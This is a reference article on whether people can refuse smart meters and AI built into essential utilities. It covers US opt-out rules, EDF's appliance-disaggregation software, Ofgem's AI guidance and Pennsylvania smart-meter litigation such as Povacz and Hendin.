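# Whether people can refuse AI systems built into essential utilities and services

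## What would it mean to refuse AI in a service you cannot do without?

An essential service is one that a household cannot reasonably live without, such as electricity, water, banking or health care. The companies and public agencies that run these services are building artificial intelligence (AI) into them, for instance to answer calls, flag suspicious accounts or predict demand. Customers seldom choose this software, and those who object to it have to find out whether they can refuse it and keep the service.

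The longest-running dispute of this kind is over smart meters, which are not themselves AI. They are digital electricity meters that record use at short intervals and communicate with the utility. American regulators, legislators and courts have argued for more than a decade over whether a household may refuse one.

### Why leaving is not an answer

A person who dislikes an app can delete it, though even that has drawbacks. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, observes that giving up a smartphone forces people to choose between privacy and staying connected to their community. Still, most apps have alternatives, and a household that uses none of them still has heat and light.

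Electricity usually reaches a home over one company's wires. A second set of lines would be wasteful, as the encyclopedia entry *Public Utilities* explains, so one firm ends up serving the territory. Some places let customers choose who sells them power, but not who delivers it. In Massachusetts, a household can buy from a competing supplier, but the local distribution company still installs and runs the meter. Banking and health care do offer several providers, but switching helps only if the new one doesn't use the AI that the customer left to avoid.

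Utility law makes up for customers' inability to leave by giving utilities a duty to serve them. The Building Decarbonization Coalition's *Decarbonizing the Obligation to Serve* (2024) describes this duty as a bargain in which the utility must offer service to anyone in its territory who asks, and in return gets control of a market, access to public property and rights of way. The law professor Heather Payne calls the duty a bedrock principle of state utility regulation and notes that every US state has adopted some form of it, for future customers as well as present ones. The wording varies by state. Alaska's statute, which the coalition reproduces in *Obligation to Serve in Every State*, requires "adequate, efficient, and safe" service that is also reasonably continuous.

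A utility can be required to supply electricity without being required to use the equipment a customer prefers. In January 2025 the South Dakota Public Utilities Commission (2025) told two people who had written about smart meters that no rule obliged their utility, Xcel Energy, to let customers opt out of a technological upgrade. The commission said that whether to allow opt-outs was a business decision for the company.

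The main disagreement is over whether to treat refusal as part of a person's autonomy or to treat the service as a shared system that nobody can tailor to each customer. Kane takes the first view and uses medical research as a model, because participants learn what they are agreeing to and may withdraw at any time. The South Dakota commission argued along the lines of the second view, saying that a single type of meter lets a utility serve everyone consistently and avoid the cost of manual readings.

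### What each kind of meter records and sends

An analog meter is a mechanical device that shows a running total, which someone has to come and read. The utility bills for the difference between the new reading and the last one. A sample in Xcel Energy's *Electric Bills for Customers with Smart Meters or Non-Communicating Meters* (2022) has a current reading of 7,153 and a previous one of 7,056, so the household used 97 kilowatt-hours. That figure doesn't show whether the family ran the dryer at noon or at three in the morning. A customer whose meter only adds up total use therefore pays the same rate at every hour, according to the Australian government guide *The electricity meter family*.

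According to IEEE's *Smart Meters*, a smart meter typically records consumption every 15 to 60 minutes. At the 15-minute setting, it takes 96 readings a day, or nearly 2,900 a month, compared with one a month from an analog meter. These short-period readings are called interval data. The smart meter sends them to the utility automatically, and the utility can send commands back. In many models, one of those commands cuts off the supply.

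Official US statistics use a slightly less demanding definition. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, counts a meter as "advanced" if it records use at least hourly and delivers the data at least daily. FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* takes this definition from the federal energy statistics agency. It excludes older meters that transmit billing readings by radio but cannot receive commands, so a household can have a meter with a radio that is not a smart meter.

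Many utilities give customers who refuse a smart meter a non-communicating meter, a digital meter with no working transmitter. It may still record when a household uses power, though it is easy to mistake for a return to the old technology. The Electricity Authority's *Meters*, from New Zealand's electricity regulator, describes such meters as working the same way as smart meters except that a person reads them. In Colorado, Xcel's sample bill is identical for smart and non-communicating meters and splits 274 kilowatt-hours into 45 at peak hours, 18 at mid-peak and 211 off-peak. Xcel's non-communicating meter therefore tracks when the household used power, but in less detail than full interval data would show. The Canadian utility BC Hydro has a "radio-off" meter with a port through which staff can download its data by hand. Roseville Electric Utility's *Meter Upgrade Opt-Out Program*, from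 a city-owned utility in California, however, rules out any access to interval data from its non-communicating meter.

Utilities and legislators also use "non-communicating" loosely. The Sacramento utility SMUD applies it to an analog meter. According to the State of Maine's *Smart Meter Info*, Central Maine Power customers who opt out may keep a working mechanical meter, while Versant customers who opt out still get an advanced meter that does not communicate. A customer who hears the term from a call center learns that the radio is off but would still need to ask what the meter stores.

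### Why the smart meter is the precedent to study

Few digital systems have entered as many homes as advanced meters without the occupants asking for them. According to FERC, the United States had 6.7 million advanced meters in 2007, or 4.7% of all meters. By the end of 2023 it had 128.4 million, or 76.8%.

Objections to smart meters are documented because a utility generally needs a regulator's approval to charge customers for refusing one. *Smart Meter Opt-Out Policies* (Shea and Bell, 2019), a state-by-state survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures, found at least seven states with statewide policies that let customers opt out and another 22 where regulators had ruled utility by utility. Pennsylvania law allowed no opt-out. The survey is now seven years old and the fees it lists are out of date, but the range of opt-out rules it records for a single device has no obvious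 equal among digital systems. The rules are still changing. Colorado passed a new law in 2025, and in the same month Rhode Island's regulator approved a statewide rollout with an opt-out.

Much depends on what happens when the customer does nothing. An opt-out system applies unless the person objects, while an opt-in system applies only if the person agrees. Shea and Bell found only one state with an opt-in for smart meters, New Hampshire, where the utility needs the owner's written consent before installing one. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1175* (2025) uses the term "opt-in program", but the program is actually an opt-out. The largest investor-owned utilities send notices 90, 60 and 30 days before installation, and a household that does not respond to defer or reject the smart meter gets one.

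Under the same act, those who refuse are entitled to a "traditional" meter, which does not communicate electronically and which the utility reads by hand. The definition does not make clear whether a digital meter that sorts use by time of day counts as traditional.

### Five things people call refusing

Customers who say they "refused the smart meter" may have refused the device itself or only its detailed data collection. Alliant Energy offers residential customers in Iowa both options. They can keep an existing analog meter for $4.06 a month, or accept a smart meter in "opt-out mode", which transmits one reading a month at no extra charge. The free option prevents detailed data collection, or at least its transmission, but leaves the device on the wall. It might satisfy someone worried about a record of their daily routine, but not someone who wants no such equipment in the house.

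Refusing the collection of data also differs from refusing a later use of it. In April 2026 the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Notice of Filings, Public Hearing, and Request for Comments* set out a plan by the state's three electric distribution companies to share smart meter data with a customer's competing supplier, or with the town program that buys the customer's power, unless the customer opts out on a website. Opting out would stop the sharing, but the distribution company would still collect the data. Customers can sometimes refuse the pricing that comes with a smart meter, too. Xcel's customers in Colorado were automatically moved to rates that vary by time of day once they had smart meters. They can leave those rates with 30 days' notice, according to the Town of Superior's *Xcel Energy's Smart Meters*, but the meter stays in place.

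Declining an automated decision, which involves no device, means objecting to software making all or most of a decision about a person, such as whether they get a loan or qualify for a benefit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents regulators with a choice between letting people opt out and protecting them with strong safeguards. Safeguards may well do more good than an opt-out that hardly anyone uses, but they do not let a person refuse. The paper also cites 2023 research by Pruss showing that the staff who operate such tools sometimes choose not to use them. A caseworker may therefore decide an application without the software, and the applicant may never know.

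Asking for a human can mean asking for a human alternative, where a person provides the same service and the customer doesn't deal with the AI. It can also mean asking for human review, where a person reconsiders a decision the software has made. Neither guarantees that AI plays no part, because the bank employee who answers the phone may be reading an AI-generated risk score off a screen.

Last, a person can leave the service, which is how people ordinarily refuse AI in an app. Leaving an electricity provider means generating one's own power or going without, and few households can manage either.

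### Five tests, and one household

People may be offered an opt-out that they cannot use in practice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes people who seem to face a meaningful choice while their capacity to make one weakens, and argues that disadvantaged groups are least able to absorb the harm when things go wrong. The paper is about transformative and irrevocable decisions, which are far weightier than a choice about a meter, but the same gap between an apparent choice and a usable one exists there on a smaller scale.

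Meaningful refusal, as this reference uses the term, has to pass five tests:

1. The provider offers it.
2. The person knows about it.
3. The person can afford it.
4. The service stays intact.
5. What the person refused actually stops.

These tests are this reference's own yardstick. No statute or court lays them down as a set.

An imaginary family in Greenfield, Massachusetts, has an old mechanical meter and an ordinary residential account with the utility Eversource. The state's utilities expect all customers to have smart meters by the end of 2027, according to the Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources. The family has just received a letter about its own smart meter.

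Eversource lets some customers opt out of a smart meter. Its *Opting Out of a Smart Meter* limits this to customers in four residential rate classes who have already received the mailed notice, and the family meets both conditions. Most commercial customers of National Grid, the state's other large electric utility, cannot opt out. In Iowa, a household with its own solar panels on Alliant's system must take a smart meter, though it may pay to have the meter moved elsewhere on the property.

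The family probably knows about the option as well. Customers get three letters, 90, 60 and 30 days before installation, the Greenfield Recorder reported. About 300 had called about opting out since the rollout began, roughly 0.1% of Eversource customers. The number could be so low because almost nobody minds the meters, or equally because people threw the letters away or were put off by the price of opting out.

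Manual readings cost $34 a month, or $408 a year, with a possible one-time charge of $42. A comfortable household can pay that to refuse on principle, but for a family already behind on its bills, the offer fails the third test and is of little use, however clearly the letter explains it.

If they do pay, they still get electricity over the same wires, but refusing can make the service somewhat worse. Roseville's non-communicating meters do not detect outages. For customers who refuse, Alliant reads the meter only twice a year and estimates the other ten bills.

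Whether the refusal works depends on what the family objected to. If they objected to the radio signal, it works. If they objected to a record of when they are home and awake, the outcome depends on what their particular non-communicating meter stores and whether anyone downloads it. If they wanted to keep their old meter, the refusal fails, because Eversource removes it even when a customer opts out. National Grid's *Smart Meters* justifies the same practice on the grounds that older meters are not compatible with today's grid.

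A successful refusal may not last, either. In Roseville, a customer who has opted out and then moves within the city has to apply and pay the set-up fee again, and the utility installs an advanced meter in the home they left.

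## Where is AI already built into utilities, and could one customer be left out of it?

How far a person can refuse AI depends partly on how the software works, whatever the law or the utility allows. A utility could drop one household from a weekly analysis of meter data by changing a setting on the account. Dropping the household from a forecast of the neighborhood's demand would not be useful, because the family would still draw its power from a grid that operators run with the help of that forecast.

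According to *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), a guide from Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, energy companies there have moved since May 2025 from early AI pilots to growing operational use. Ofgem's *Call for input* on a test environment for AI lists three current uses: predicting demand, maintaining and managing the grid, and supporting contacts with customers. Energy companies can also use AI to analyze meter data, detect theft and score customers who may not pay. Ofgem's guide has examples of meter-data analysis but none of theft detection or debt scoring, and it is harder to establish how widely companies use AI for those two purposes.

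### How software works out which appliances are running

Load disaggregation software infers from a home's total power use which appliances are running. *NILMFormer* (Petralia and Charpentier, 2025) describes a system that the French electricity company EDF applies every week to about 3.6 million customers who have consented to the analysis. It uses half-hourly readings from French smart meters.

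The method starts from the fact that the power a meter measures at time t is the sum of what each appliance draws, plus some measurement error:

x(t) = a₁(t) + a₂(t) + … + a_N(t) + ε(t)

The meter measures x(t), and the software has to estimate the terms on the right side of the equation. Many combinations of appliances add up to the same total, so the equation alone has no single solution. To narrow down the possibilities, EDF's researchers trained neural networks on data from homes where separate meters had recorded individual appliances. They had data from more than 350 such homes for heating, hot water and washing, but from only 24 for electric cars.

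For each customer, the software then goes through these steps:

1. It cuts the readings into windows. A window of 128 half-hour readings, one of the sizes the researchers tested, covers 64 hours.
2. It subtracts the window's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. This leaves the shape of the rises and falls. The software keeps the two numbers as well, because the same shape at 200 watts and at 2,000 watts points to different appliances.
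3. It adds the time and date of each reading, since dishwashers tend to run after meals and electric cars often charge at night.
4. A network trained for one appliance estimates that appliance's power at every reading and converts the result back into watts.
5. The software repeats this with a separate network for each appliance and adds up the estimates by day, week or month.

Customers see the result in an app, as each appliance's share of their total use. Many seem to want this information, because the appliance page accounted for 6.2 million of the app's 7 million visits in the last quarter of 2024. EDF has also used the results for its own planning. On the island of La Réunion, it worked out exactly when a group of consenting customers charged their electric cars.

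EDF already leaves out customers who have not consented. The networks process each home's readings separately, so leaving one customer out does not affect the others' results.

### What a three-minute kettle looks like

Suppose the family in Greenfield runs a 2,000-watt kettle for three minutes, or 0.05 hours. The kettle uses 2 kilowatts × 0.05 hours = 0.1 kilowatt-hours. A meter that records 15-minute averages would show this as 0.1 kilowatt-hours ÷ 0.25 hours = 0.4 kilowatts, or 400 watts. An electric car that charges at 7,000 watts for three hours looks much the same at any of these intervals.

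| Length of each reading | What the kettle adds | Readings it affects | What the car adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2,000 watts | 180 | 7,000 watts |
| 1 minute | 2,000 watts | 3 | 7,000 watts |
| 15 minutes | 400 watts | 1 | 7,000 watts |
| 30 minutes | 200 watts | 1 | 7,000 watts |
| 60 minutes | 100 watts | 1 | 7,000 watts |

These figures assume that both appliances start at the beginning of an interval. If the kettle boils across two intervals, the 400 watts it adds is split into smaller increases, such as 133 watts in one and 267 in the other. One-second data shows the kettle as a sharp spike with a clear start and end, but in 15-minute data the extra 400 watts could equally come from a 400-watt appliance that ran the whole time.

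Tests on real homes show the same pattern. In *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (2023), the best software's score for detecting kettles rose by 0.2 when readings came every minute instead of every 30 minutes. Petralia and Charpentier measured how far their estimates overlapped with an appliance's true consumption, where 1 is a perfect match. Their estimates for electric cars scored about 0.62 even with half-hourly readings. Those for washing machines, dishwashers and dryers as a group scored only 0.21 with readings every ten minutes.

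Finer data do not make the software reliable, though. *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (Ombiro, 2026) used readings taken about every eight seconds in 20 British homes. Its main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of an appliance's running time that the software detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The best models scored 0.548 overall when tested on data from homes that were also in the training data, but 0.447 on homes that were not. For kettles, the score fell from 0.570 to 0.421. In the unfamiliar homes, the software detected about 37% of the kettles' running time, and about half of its kettle detections were correct.

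Ombiro also shows why a utility or vendor's claim of high accuracy may mean little. Two models that never detected a microwave were still 99.6% accurate, because a microwave is off nearly all the time.

Recent models are more flexible. *Ask for Any Appliance* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a single model that looks for whichever appliance the user describes in words. It scored 0.556 on detecting separate occasions of use in data recorded at intervals of seconds, a different test from Ombiro's, so the results are not directly comparable. Giving the model ten recorded examples of an appliance missing from its training, without retraining it, helped somewhat with microwaves and not at all with dishwashers. If the method improves, a company could search readings it already holds for other appliances, and a customer who agreed to an analysis of their heating might not expect one of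 their microwave.

### What a household gives away without the details

Software that misses most of the kettle's running time may still show when people are at home. *BMI* (2020), a study of using smart meter readings to help identify fuel poverty, treats half-hourly data as enough to detect occupancy but not to identify appliances reliably. Ofgem warns that detailed energy data could reveal residents' routines. An American court considered the same concern in a case about 15-minute readings in Naperville, Illinois.

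A household can reveal a lot about its electricity use without half-hourly meter data. In *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data*, Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues (2026) estimated how an Irish home's electricity use was divided among nine categories, such as cooking and car charging. Their estimates of each category's share were off by an average of 18 percentage points when they used only half-hourly meter data, 3.3 points when they used only a questionnaire about the home and its appliances, and 3.2 points when they used both.

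This study covered one home, and the researchers compared their results with estimates from the energy supplier's app, not with separately metered appliances. In a British house that did have such meters, adding the questionnaire reduced the error only from 8.7 points to 7.4. Still, before EDF had its current system, it estimated its customers' yearly consumption by appliance from their total monthly consumption and facts such as which appliances they owned. So a family that keeps a mechanical meter could still end up with an appliance profile if it has answered the company's questions.

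### AI chips inside the meter

EDF does its analysis on remote servers, but some companies want to do more of it at the customer's home. According to Canary Media, earlier American smart meters had cheap chips designed for a preset list of tasks. Utilidata, a grid technology company, and the chipmaker Nvidia have developed a more powerful module that can run AI on site.

The evidence for actual use is thin. St. John reports in *How AI chips could make smart meters smarter* that the chip was installed in a meter attachment in Lake Placid, New York. Latitude Media's *Aclara joins Nvidia and Utilidata in bringing AI to the smart meter* covers an announcement by the first meter maker to adopt the module, not a rollout. A separate Latitude Media article on costs notes that chip companies and utilities still have to persuade regulators to approve the spending. Idaho National Laboratory's *AMI 2.0*,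 updated in February 2026, gives the wider class of second-generation meters the top score for technical readiness, but that score measures how mature the technology is, not how many homes have it.

With such a chip, software in the meter could analyze a household's readings even with the radio switched off. This is plausible because the model that Wang and colleagues built takes up only 15 megabytes and processes a request in milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

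Local analysis might suit a customer who mainly objects to a stored record, because the utility would have less need to collect the raw readings. A customer who objects to the analysis itself would need the utility to disable the software on that one meter or fit a different meter.

### Looking for theft and faults

A utility can look for theft by comparing the electricity that enters a street with what the meters there record. Suppose a transformer delivers 500 kilowatt-hours in a day, the meters add up to 470, and the wires normally lose 10. That leaves 20 kilowatt-hours unexplained. This comparison needs no AI, but machine learning can rank homes by how unusual their readings are compared with their own history and their neighbors' use. An inspector would then have to visit, since a sudden drop may only mean that the family is on vacation. The utility has a reason not to tell the customer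 beforehand, since a thief could hide the evidence.

One household's refusal would make theft harder to detect across its whole street. If that household's meter is read only once a month, the utility can't tell on a given day whether 20 missing kilowatt-hours were stolen or used by the household. The utility could install another meter on the line outside or send inspectors more often, but either would cost money. An opt-out from theft detection would also appeal most to people who steal electricity, so a regulator seems very unlikely to grant one.

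Fault detection relies less on personal data. Ofgem's examples, such as predicting when equipment will fail and where a storm will damage the network, depend mostly on data about machinery and weather. Engineers use these predictions to plan repairs, and a household cannot opt out of having a shared transformer inspected. A household can go without a smart meter's outage alerts, as Roseville's opt-out customers do, but it then presumably has to report its own outages.

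### Scores for credit and collections

A credit or collections score predicts whether a customer will pay. The likely inputs are past bills, missed payments and requests for more time. Staff or another program can use the score to choose whether to send a reminder, require a deposit or offer a payment plan, and conceivably to decide whom to disconnect.

Energy data could also feed into such a score. Ofgem warns that suppliers with opaque models may infer a household's social and economic circumstances from its energy use, and that these inferences could affect its prices, available tariffs or access to services without the customer understanding why. Ofgem asks companies to tell customers how their data is used, and suggests also explaining the main factors behind AI-assisted decisions that materially affect them.

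The same technique can help people. Ofgem proposes using AI to find customers in vulnerable circumstances, for example to add them to registers for priority support. A customer who opted out of all scoring might be left out of that search.

Leaving one account out is technically simple, because an employee can read the payment history and decide. This takes staff time, which would grow with the number of people who asked. If a customer only withholds data, the company can still calculate a score from whatever it has left. This may disadvantage people who leave few digital traces. Ofgem points out that digitally excluded customers may be poorly represented in training data, which makes unfair treatment of them hard to spot.

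### Chat agents, and the employee who uses AI

A chat agent answers a customer's question, perhaps using details of the account. Ofgem and the Energy Ombudsman, which handles complaints, acknowledge in *Understanding AI in the energy sector* that some people may not realize they are dealing with AI. They tell companies to be open about using it and to make a human easy to reach. They also want alternatives for people who cannot or do not want to use digital tools.

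A chat agent is the easiest of these uses to avoid, because a person can do the same job and other customers lose at most a place in the queue. Avoiding AI gets harder if the company also puts an AI voice agent on its phone line, since people call to avoid the chatbot.

An employee who answers a customer's call may also rely on AI. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, Ofgem reported that energy companies already used AI to summarize case histories and draft email replies for their staff. If a summary leaves out a medical condition that the customer had mentioned before, the employee may not know to ask about it. The company could mark an account so that staff read the full history instead, though calls would take longer, but customers are unlikely to request this unless they know the summaries exist.

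The industry seems to be heading toward this mixture. Participants in the workshops behind Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) favored decisions that are "human-led, AI-assisted".

### Forecasting and running the grid

Forecasting software uses weather data and records of past demand to estimate how much electricity people will use and how much wind and solar power will be available. Grid operators plan around these estimates, and in some systems the software also acts on them, for instance by charging or discharging a battery. Households are unlikely to notice any of this.

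In Britain, a government-funded review from 2025 found that AI for flexible networks and electric car charging was already having a national-scale impact on decarbonization, according to Energy Systems Catapult's *New report tracks AI’s role in delivering decarbonisation*. Lucy Yu, the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, recommends going further, with a transition to "AI-enabled, risk-based operation and planning" and clear governance as the systems become more autonomous. Her recommendations are in *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), a review whose final report came out in September 2026.

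A family that withholds its electricity readings from an AI forecast still can't get power from a grid run without AI. Suppose the forecast covers 10,000 similar homes. Without one family's readings, the forecaster loses one ten-thousandth of the data and can fill the gap from the other homes. Substation instruments still measure the family's demand as part of the total. If the forecast is so wrong that the power fails, the family loses power too.

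Managed car charging is an exception. The software sends commands to individually identifiable chargers, so the company can take one off its list. The driver might lose a discount, and the grid would lose a little flexibility.

Residents may want their readings kept out of a model's training data to protect their privacy. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) describes an attack on models that fill gaps in data such as smart meter readings. By looking for peaks in a stretch of readings that the attacker cannot see, the attack can expose when a resident was active. Leaving a household out takes almost no effort before training, but afterward it may require replacing the whole model. Ofgem tells companies that no practical and robust method yet exists for removing data from a trained AI system, and one remedy it suggests is to delete the model and train a new one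 without the data.

### What Ofgem tells companies about customer choice

Ofgem published its first AI guidance in May 2025 and a second edition in May 2026. The guidance is voluntary, and Ofgem describes it as good practice that it encourages the sector to adopt. But companies' license conditions are binding and require them to treat customers fairly whether or not they use AI. Ofgem can impose penalties of up to 10% of turnover for breaching them.

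The guidance adds little on refusal. Companies must enable people to opt in, opt out or have their data erased "where legally required", so customers have these rights only if another law grants them. Ofgem's joint advice with the Ombudsman goes further by covering people who simply do not want digital tools. It also invites complaints to the Ombudsman when AI "removes choice". But an alternative to a digital tool mostly helps customers contact the company, and the advice does not describe a way to avoid being scored or included in a forecast.

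Energy UK (2025), the industry's trade association, asked Ofgem to soften its good practice sections by replacing "should be" with "could be". It also objected to a draft line that expected companies to designate an AI officer. The 2026 edition still uses "should" throughout, but it now asks companies only to consider the benefits of designating one.

Checking whether an opt-out worked would be difficult at present. In its *AI assurance call for input* (2026), Ofgem was still asking what tools exist for testing, monitoring and auditing AI in the energy sector, and how mature they are. A customer can see which meter is installed, but to find out whether a company has stopped scoring their account, they have to take its word or rely on an auditor.

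### Which uses could leave one household out

In the table, "costly" means the utility would need extra equipment or staff time, and "meaningless" means the household would still be affected by the results.

| Use of AI | Individual refusal | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of meter data | Possible on a server, costly with a chip in the meter | The utility skips the account, or disables the software or replaces the meter |
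| Detection of theft and faults | Costly for theft, mostly meaningless for faults | More inspections or another meter for theft; shared equipment still serves the home |
| Credit and collections scores | Possible but costly | An employee assesses the account, and the customer may miss offers of help |
| Chat and voice agents | Possible | A person answers; avoiding AI summaries as well takes a separate instruction to staff |
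| Forecasting and grid control | Meaningless, except for managed devices such as car chargers | The household can withhold its data but still depends on the same grid |

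## May a household refuse a smart meter?

In the United States, whether a household may refuse a smart meter depends mostly on the state. A household in Philadelphia cannot refuse one, even for a fee, because Pennsylvania's highest court has interpreted state law to require a smart meter in every home that a large utility serves. A Missouri statute has let customers opt out since July 2026. In Maine, a household can stop its meter from transmitting but may still have to accept a smart meter.

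Pennsylvania is the best place to start, because customers there took the question to the state Supreme Court and got a long, reasoned answer.

### The argument over "furnish"

Pennsylvania's Act 129 of 2008 aimed to reduce electricity use. It requires distribution companies with more than 100,000 customers to "furnish smart meter technology" in three situations: when a customer asks for a meter and agrees to pay for it, in new buildings, and "in accordance with a depreciation schedule not to exceed 15 years". The act does not plainly require a smart meter in every home, and it has no provision that lets a household decline one.

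The state's Public Utility Commission interpreted the act as covering everyone, and in 2009 it ordered the companies to install smart meters throughout their territories, with no opt-out. When PECO, formerly the Philadelphia Electric Company, announced that it would replace its customers' meters, Maria Povacz and three others refused, saying they were hypersensitive to the radio signals that smart meters emit. PECO warned that it would shut off their electricity unless they allowed the installation. These facts come from *Povacz, et al. v. PUC, et al*, the 2022 Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision that settled the dispute.

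The customers complained to the commission, where an administrative law judge ruled that they could not opt out but agreed to hear their health claims. The judge found that Povacz had not shown the radio signals made her ill, but thought some other aspect of the meter affected her, and ordered PECO to move it away from her house at the company's expense. The commission then overturned that order, and all four customers lost.

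The customers did better in October 2020 at the Commonwealth Court, which hears appeals from the commission. Its judges cited a Webster's dictionary that defines "furnish" as "to provide with what is needed" and "supply, give". They reasoned that a duty to supply something does not force anyone to accept it.

The court sent the cases back so that the commission could consider other arrangements, such as switching off the radio, using a wired meter or moving the meter away from the house, but it did not give customers a general right to opt out. It saw no evidence that these arrangements would cost PECO an unreasonable amount, and it found it hard to imagine many customers asking for them.

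Pennsylvania utilities had already spent over $2 billion on smart meters, according to Government Technology's *Courts Throw Wrench into Pennsylvania Smart Meters Plan*, and PECO told the state Supreme Court that the lower court's decision put nearly a decade of work at risk.

It is hard to tell how many people would have refused. Utility Dive reported that 74 formal complaints about smart meters were pending before the commission in October 2020, when PECO alone had installed more than 1.72 million meters. Even if every complaint had come from a PECO customer, that would be one for about every 23,000 meters. But a formal complaint involves hearings and possibly lawyers, so more people would surely have used a simple opt-out form. If the same share had asked to opt out as called Eversource about it in Massachusetts, roughly 0.1%, PECO would have had about 1,700 requests.

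### Why the state Supreme Court disagreed

The state Supreme Court reversed the Commonwealth Court in August 2022. In an opinion that four other justices joined, Justice Donohue focused on what the rest of Act 129 would mean if customers could refuse smart meters, rather than on dictionary definitions.

The act gave each company nine months to file a plan for buying and installing smart meters. Companies also had to cut their customers' total consumption by at least 3% and peak demand by at least 4.5% by May 2013, or face a penalty of $1 million to $20 million. The court reasoned that a company could not plan on this scale without knowing how many customers would accept a meter.

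This planning argument seems weaker than the court made it sound. Utilities in Colorado and Massachusetts plan large rollouts while letting households opt out, and they can estimate how many will. But the customers' reading implied an opt-in system, which would be harder to plan for because the company would start with no one signed up.

The court also relied on the clause about depreciation, the practice of spreading the cost of equipment over its useful life. Suppose a company pays $150 for a mechanical meter and recovers the money at $10 a year for 15 years. If it removes the meter after nine years, it still has $60 to recover. The justices interpreted the clause as letting companies recover such balances while they installed new meters. The court argued that legislators would have had little reason to provide for this unless they expected all the old meters to be replaced.

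The customers argued instead that depreciation is an accounting term and that the clause covered only the useful life of smart meters installed on request or in new buildings. The court agreed that a depreciation schedule is not an installation schedule, and admitted that the clause was "not optimally worded". But it pointed out that another part of the act requires suppliers to offer special rates to customers who received smart meters under this clause. On the customers' reading, most existing households would never have a meter that qualified them for those rates.

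The court's most persuasive evidence is the act's provision that customers "may elect to participate" in the same time-of-day rates. Legislators therefore knew how to write a choice into the law, and they did so for the pricing but not for the meter. The court added that they had had "decades" to insert an opt-out. They had had less than fourteen years, and the lack of one is poor evidence anyway, because legislatures leave laws alone for many reasons.

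These arguments rested on a view of electricity as a common service. The court wrote that distribution companies supply individual homes but "do not tailor electric service to an individual's preferences". Under PECO's tariff, the commission-approved document that sets its prices and terms, PECO chooses and owns the meter and may enter the property to replace it. Customers agree to those terms by taking electricity, and PECO may cut off anyone who denies it access. The South Dakota commission also favored a single type of meter for everyone, but it let the company decide whether to allow opt-outs. Under Pennsylvania law, neither the company nor the customer has that choice.

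### What a customer has to prove

Pennsylvania customers have one other option. Section 1501 of the state's utility code requires "adequate, efficient, safe, and reasonable service", and a customer who proves that a smart meter makes the service unsafe or unreasonable is entitled to an accommodation. The customer must show that the claim is more likely true than not, which is the usual standard in civil cases.

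For a claim about health, meeting that standard takes several steps:

1. The customer presents an expert who concludes, to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty, that smart meters emit radio waves and that such waves harm people's health.
2. An expert also concludes, to a reasonable degree of medical certainty, that the meter's emissions harmed this customer, alone or together with other sources.
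3. The utility may answer with experts of its own.
4. The commission weighs the evidence and decides whether the meter more likely than not causes the harm.

No number of inconclusive studies can satisfy the first step. Povacz and the others called this an impossible burden, given the state of the research, and argued that a risk of harm should be enough. They also said they were worse off than people who object to a power line near their home, who can move away from it, because the smart meter mandate applies everywhere in Pennsylvania. The court replied that even a reasonable fear does not show that the utility is responsible for an illness.

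The utilities' experts testified in both *Povacz* and the later *Hendin* case that there is no reliable scientific basis for concluding that smart meters' radio signals harm people. The *Povacz* customers' own expert conceded that he had no evidence that the meters would harm them. In 2021, a federal appeals court faulted the Federal Communications Commission for failing to explain why it kept its 1996 exposure limits, but the court took no position on the science.

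On this evidence, the customers were bound to lose under the Supreme Court's test, which protects only people who can show an injury or some other fault in the service. The Commonwealth Court had wanted the commission to weigh the burden of unwanted exposure against the burden on PECO of moving a meter or stopping its transmissions, even if nobody could establish the risk. That approach would have protected a person's wish to be left alone when respecting it placed little burden on the utility. The Supreme Court's test keeps unfounded fears from driving up costs, but it does not protect people who object for reasons other than harm.

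### Hendin and the cases that followed

*Povacz* controls the cases that other customers have brought since. One was Judith Hendin's, which took seven and a half years. In June 2018 she asked the commission to stop her utility, Met-Ed, from installing a smart meter at her home. She said another company's smart meter had made her ill and that her health improved after that company removed it at her doctor's request.

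In January 2026, the Commonwealth Court ruled against Judith Hendin in *Judith D. Hendin v. Public Utility Commission* (Judge Wallace, 2026). Unlike many objectors, Hendin had a doctor who stated his opinions to a reasonable degree of medical and scientific certainty. But he had learned of her sensitivity from her phone call to his office, had not examined her to confirm it, and acknowledged that he had no test that could. The court called his opinion speculative and added that the commission could have preferred Met-Ed's experts even if his evidence had qualified.

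Hendin also called the accommodation Met-Ed offered unreasonable. She had been open to moving the meter away from her house, but she lives on a steep hill of rock as hard as granite, and burying the line two feet deep would have been extremely expensive. Wallace answered that Met-Ed could accommodate her but didn't have to, because she had not proved a violation.

In its summaries of 2026 court cases, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Court refused in March to reconsider. In April, Hendin asked the state Supreme Court to take the case, and her request was still pending in early September.

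On the day it ruled against Hendin, the Commonwealth Court also rejected an appeal by John Kline, a customer of another utility, PPL. His complaint had cited health, fire safety, privacy and discrimination, and he argued that Act 129 created an opt-in program. Judge Covey (2026) held in *John Kline v. Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission* that the act provides neither an opt-out nor an opt-in. Kline also said that he should not have to prove harm, only that forcing a risky device on someone with two major medical conditions was unreasonable, but the court still required expert proof from him.

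Another couple has asked the US Supreme Court to hear their case against the Pennsylvania commission. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Hanley and Hanley (2025) argue that federal and state statutes allow a smart meter only when the customer requests one. Their reading of state law is close to the one that *Povacz* rejected.

The Hanleys' case is poorly suited to settling whether a household may refuse a smart meter. In *Orders of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania* (2025), the court denied them permission to file a late appeal, so it never ruled on their argument. The US Supreme Court also generally leaves the meaning of state statutes to state courts. Its docket, *Orpheus Hanley, et ux., Petitioners v. Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission* (2026), recorded a supporting brief from the Environmental Health Trust on July 16, 2026, and no decision up to that date.

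### When a switched-off smart meter counts as a refusal

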